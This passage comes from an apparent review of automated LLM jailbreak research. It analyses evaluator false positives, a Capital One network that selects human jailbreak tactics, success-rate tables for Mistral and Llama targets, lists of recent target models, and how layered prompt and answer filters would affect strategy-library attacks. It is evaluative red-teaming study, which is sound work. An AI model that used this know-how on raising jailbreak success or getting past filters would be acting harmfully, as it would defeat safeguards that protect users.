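In a real example from Mu's results, an evaluator from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right on 85.5% of 330 answers from which the dataset's creators had removed refusals. The published rates imply that it counted about 85 successes, about 30 of which were false.

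In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labeled only answers that a StrongREJECT evaluator had already flagged as harmful. This explains why the other evaluators did little better than chance on these answers, and it means their accuracy there is not an overall error rate. But flagged answers are the kind a library learns from. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, or 22%. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and non-harmful answers, but its description of the ratings supports the counts.

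The same researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps against occasional errors, but someone has to read the answers to catch repeated ones, which is feasible for a small library. Reading five apparent successes for each of AutoDAN-Turbo's 73 strategies would mean checking 365 answers.

### Choosing among 13,311 human tactics

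A system can also learn from past attacks without discovering any strategies. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the American bank Capital One started with the WildTeaming collection of 13,311 tactics and about 50,000 harmful requests, and trained a small neural network to choose promising combinations.

At each step, the system draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic. The network estimates each pair's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a random score that reflects both. Mixtral 8x7B writes a prompt from the highest-scoring pair, and an evaluator judges the target's answer. The network's inputs are numerical representations of the texts' meaning, so the result for one tactic also changes its estimates for similar ones. The network has only 2,201 weights in the main experiments.

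Zymet and colleagues compared choosing pairs at random with using two versions of the network. The exploring version keeps trying uncertain pairs, and the exploiting version concentrates on pairs that have worked. Each of the three methods sent 10,000 prompts to each target. The success rates below are shares of prompts, unlike the ASR defined at the start, which is a share of requests.

| Target | Random: success (%) | Exploring: success (%) | Exploiting: success (%) | Random: distinct requests | Exploring: distinct requests | Exploiting: distinct requests |
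|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2 | 36.3 | 56.7 | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8 | 15.5 | 45.0 | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 24.7 | 55.8 | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

The gains over random choice are large, but much of the exploiting version's gain came from repeating requests that the target readily answers. On Llama 3 70B, it had five times as many successes as random choice but solved only 22% more distinct requests. The exploring version solved 53% more distinct requests than random choice, making it more useful to a developer looking for a variety of weaknesses.

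What the network learned also helped on another target. Zymet and colleagues trained it on one model and used it on another without further training:

| Trained on | Tested on | Random (%) | Exploring (%) | Exploiting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | 8.8 | 18.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | 25.2 | 31.2 | 55.5 |

The exploring network trained on Mistral did better on Llama 3 than the one trained on Llama 3, which reached 15.5%. The 15.5% includes the early prompts, before the network had learned anything, which helps explain the difference. As with the main results, part of what transferred may have been information about which requests are easy.

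To test the choice of tactics alone, Zymet and colleagues let the network choose only the tactic, with up to 150 attempts for each HarmBench request. The system succeeded on 93.4% of requests to Llama 3 70B. AutoDAN-Turbo's published rate is 67.2%, but the comparison is uneven. Zymet and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier both to end each search and to count successes. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1% of failed answers, independently each time, 150 failures would produce at least one false success 78% of the time. AutoDAN-Turbo stopped when a different model gave a high rating, so it had fewer chances to benefit from the classifier's mistakes.

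This test also lacks a control like JailbreakSkill's random-order one, in which tactics are chosen at random, so it is unclear how much the network's learning added to a very large human collection. Zymet and colleagues still see value in systems such as AutoDAN-Turbo, because these systems may find tactics nobody has documented.

### Newer models and products with filters

Most of the original AutoDAN-Turbo results concern models from 2023 and 2024. Later studies have tested library systems on more recent ones, including these:

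| System | Recent targets |
|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, in re-runs | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| AutoRedTeamer, in a re-run | GPT-5.4 |
| Genesis | GPT-5 |
| ASPIRE | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| MemoAttack | Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 |
| AHA | Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

These experiments do not cover the newer flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since announced. The closest evidence for a newer Anthropic model is the earlier result for Fable 5.1, but that result comes from TAP and PAP, which do not build strategy libraries.

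AHA's targets, Claude Code and Codex, are deployed products, but they ran on other companies' open-weight models. The results therefore don't show how the products perform with Anthropic's and OpenAI's own models.

It is still unclear how well these systems work against a product that filters prompts and answers separately. An attack on such a product has to get past the first filter, get a harmful answer from the model, and then get that answer past the second filter. If the chances at the three stages were 70%, 60% and 50%, 21% of attempts would succeed. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment in which adding Llama Guard to GPT-5.2 made a fixed set of attacks less effective. But researchers assembled that combination, and the attacks did not come from a strategy library.

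Filters would probably also make it harder to build a library. If a product returned the same message for every blocked prompt, AutoDAN-Turbo could not distinguish prompts that almost worked from those that failed completely, and it would keep retrieving the same strategies. MemoAttack could still count failures but could not record partial progress. A developer could avoid this problem by testing the model without its filters, but would then have to repeat the successful attacks on the product with its filters on.
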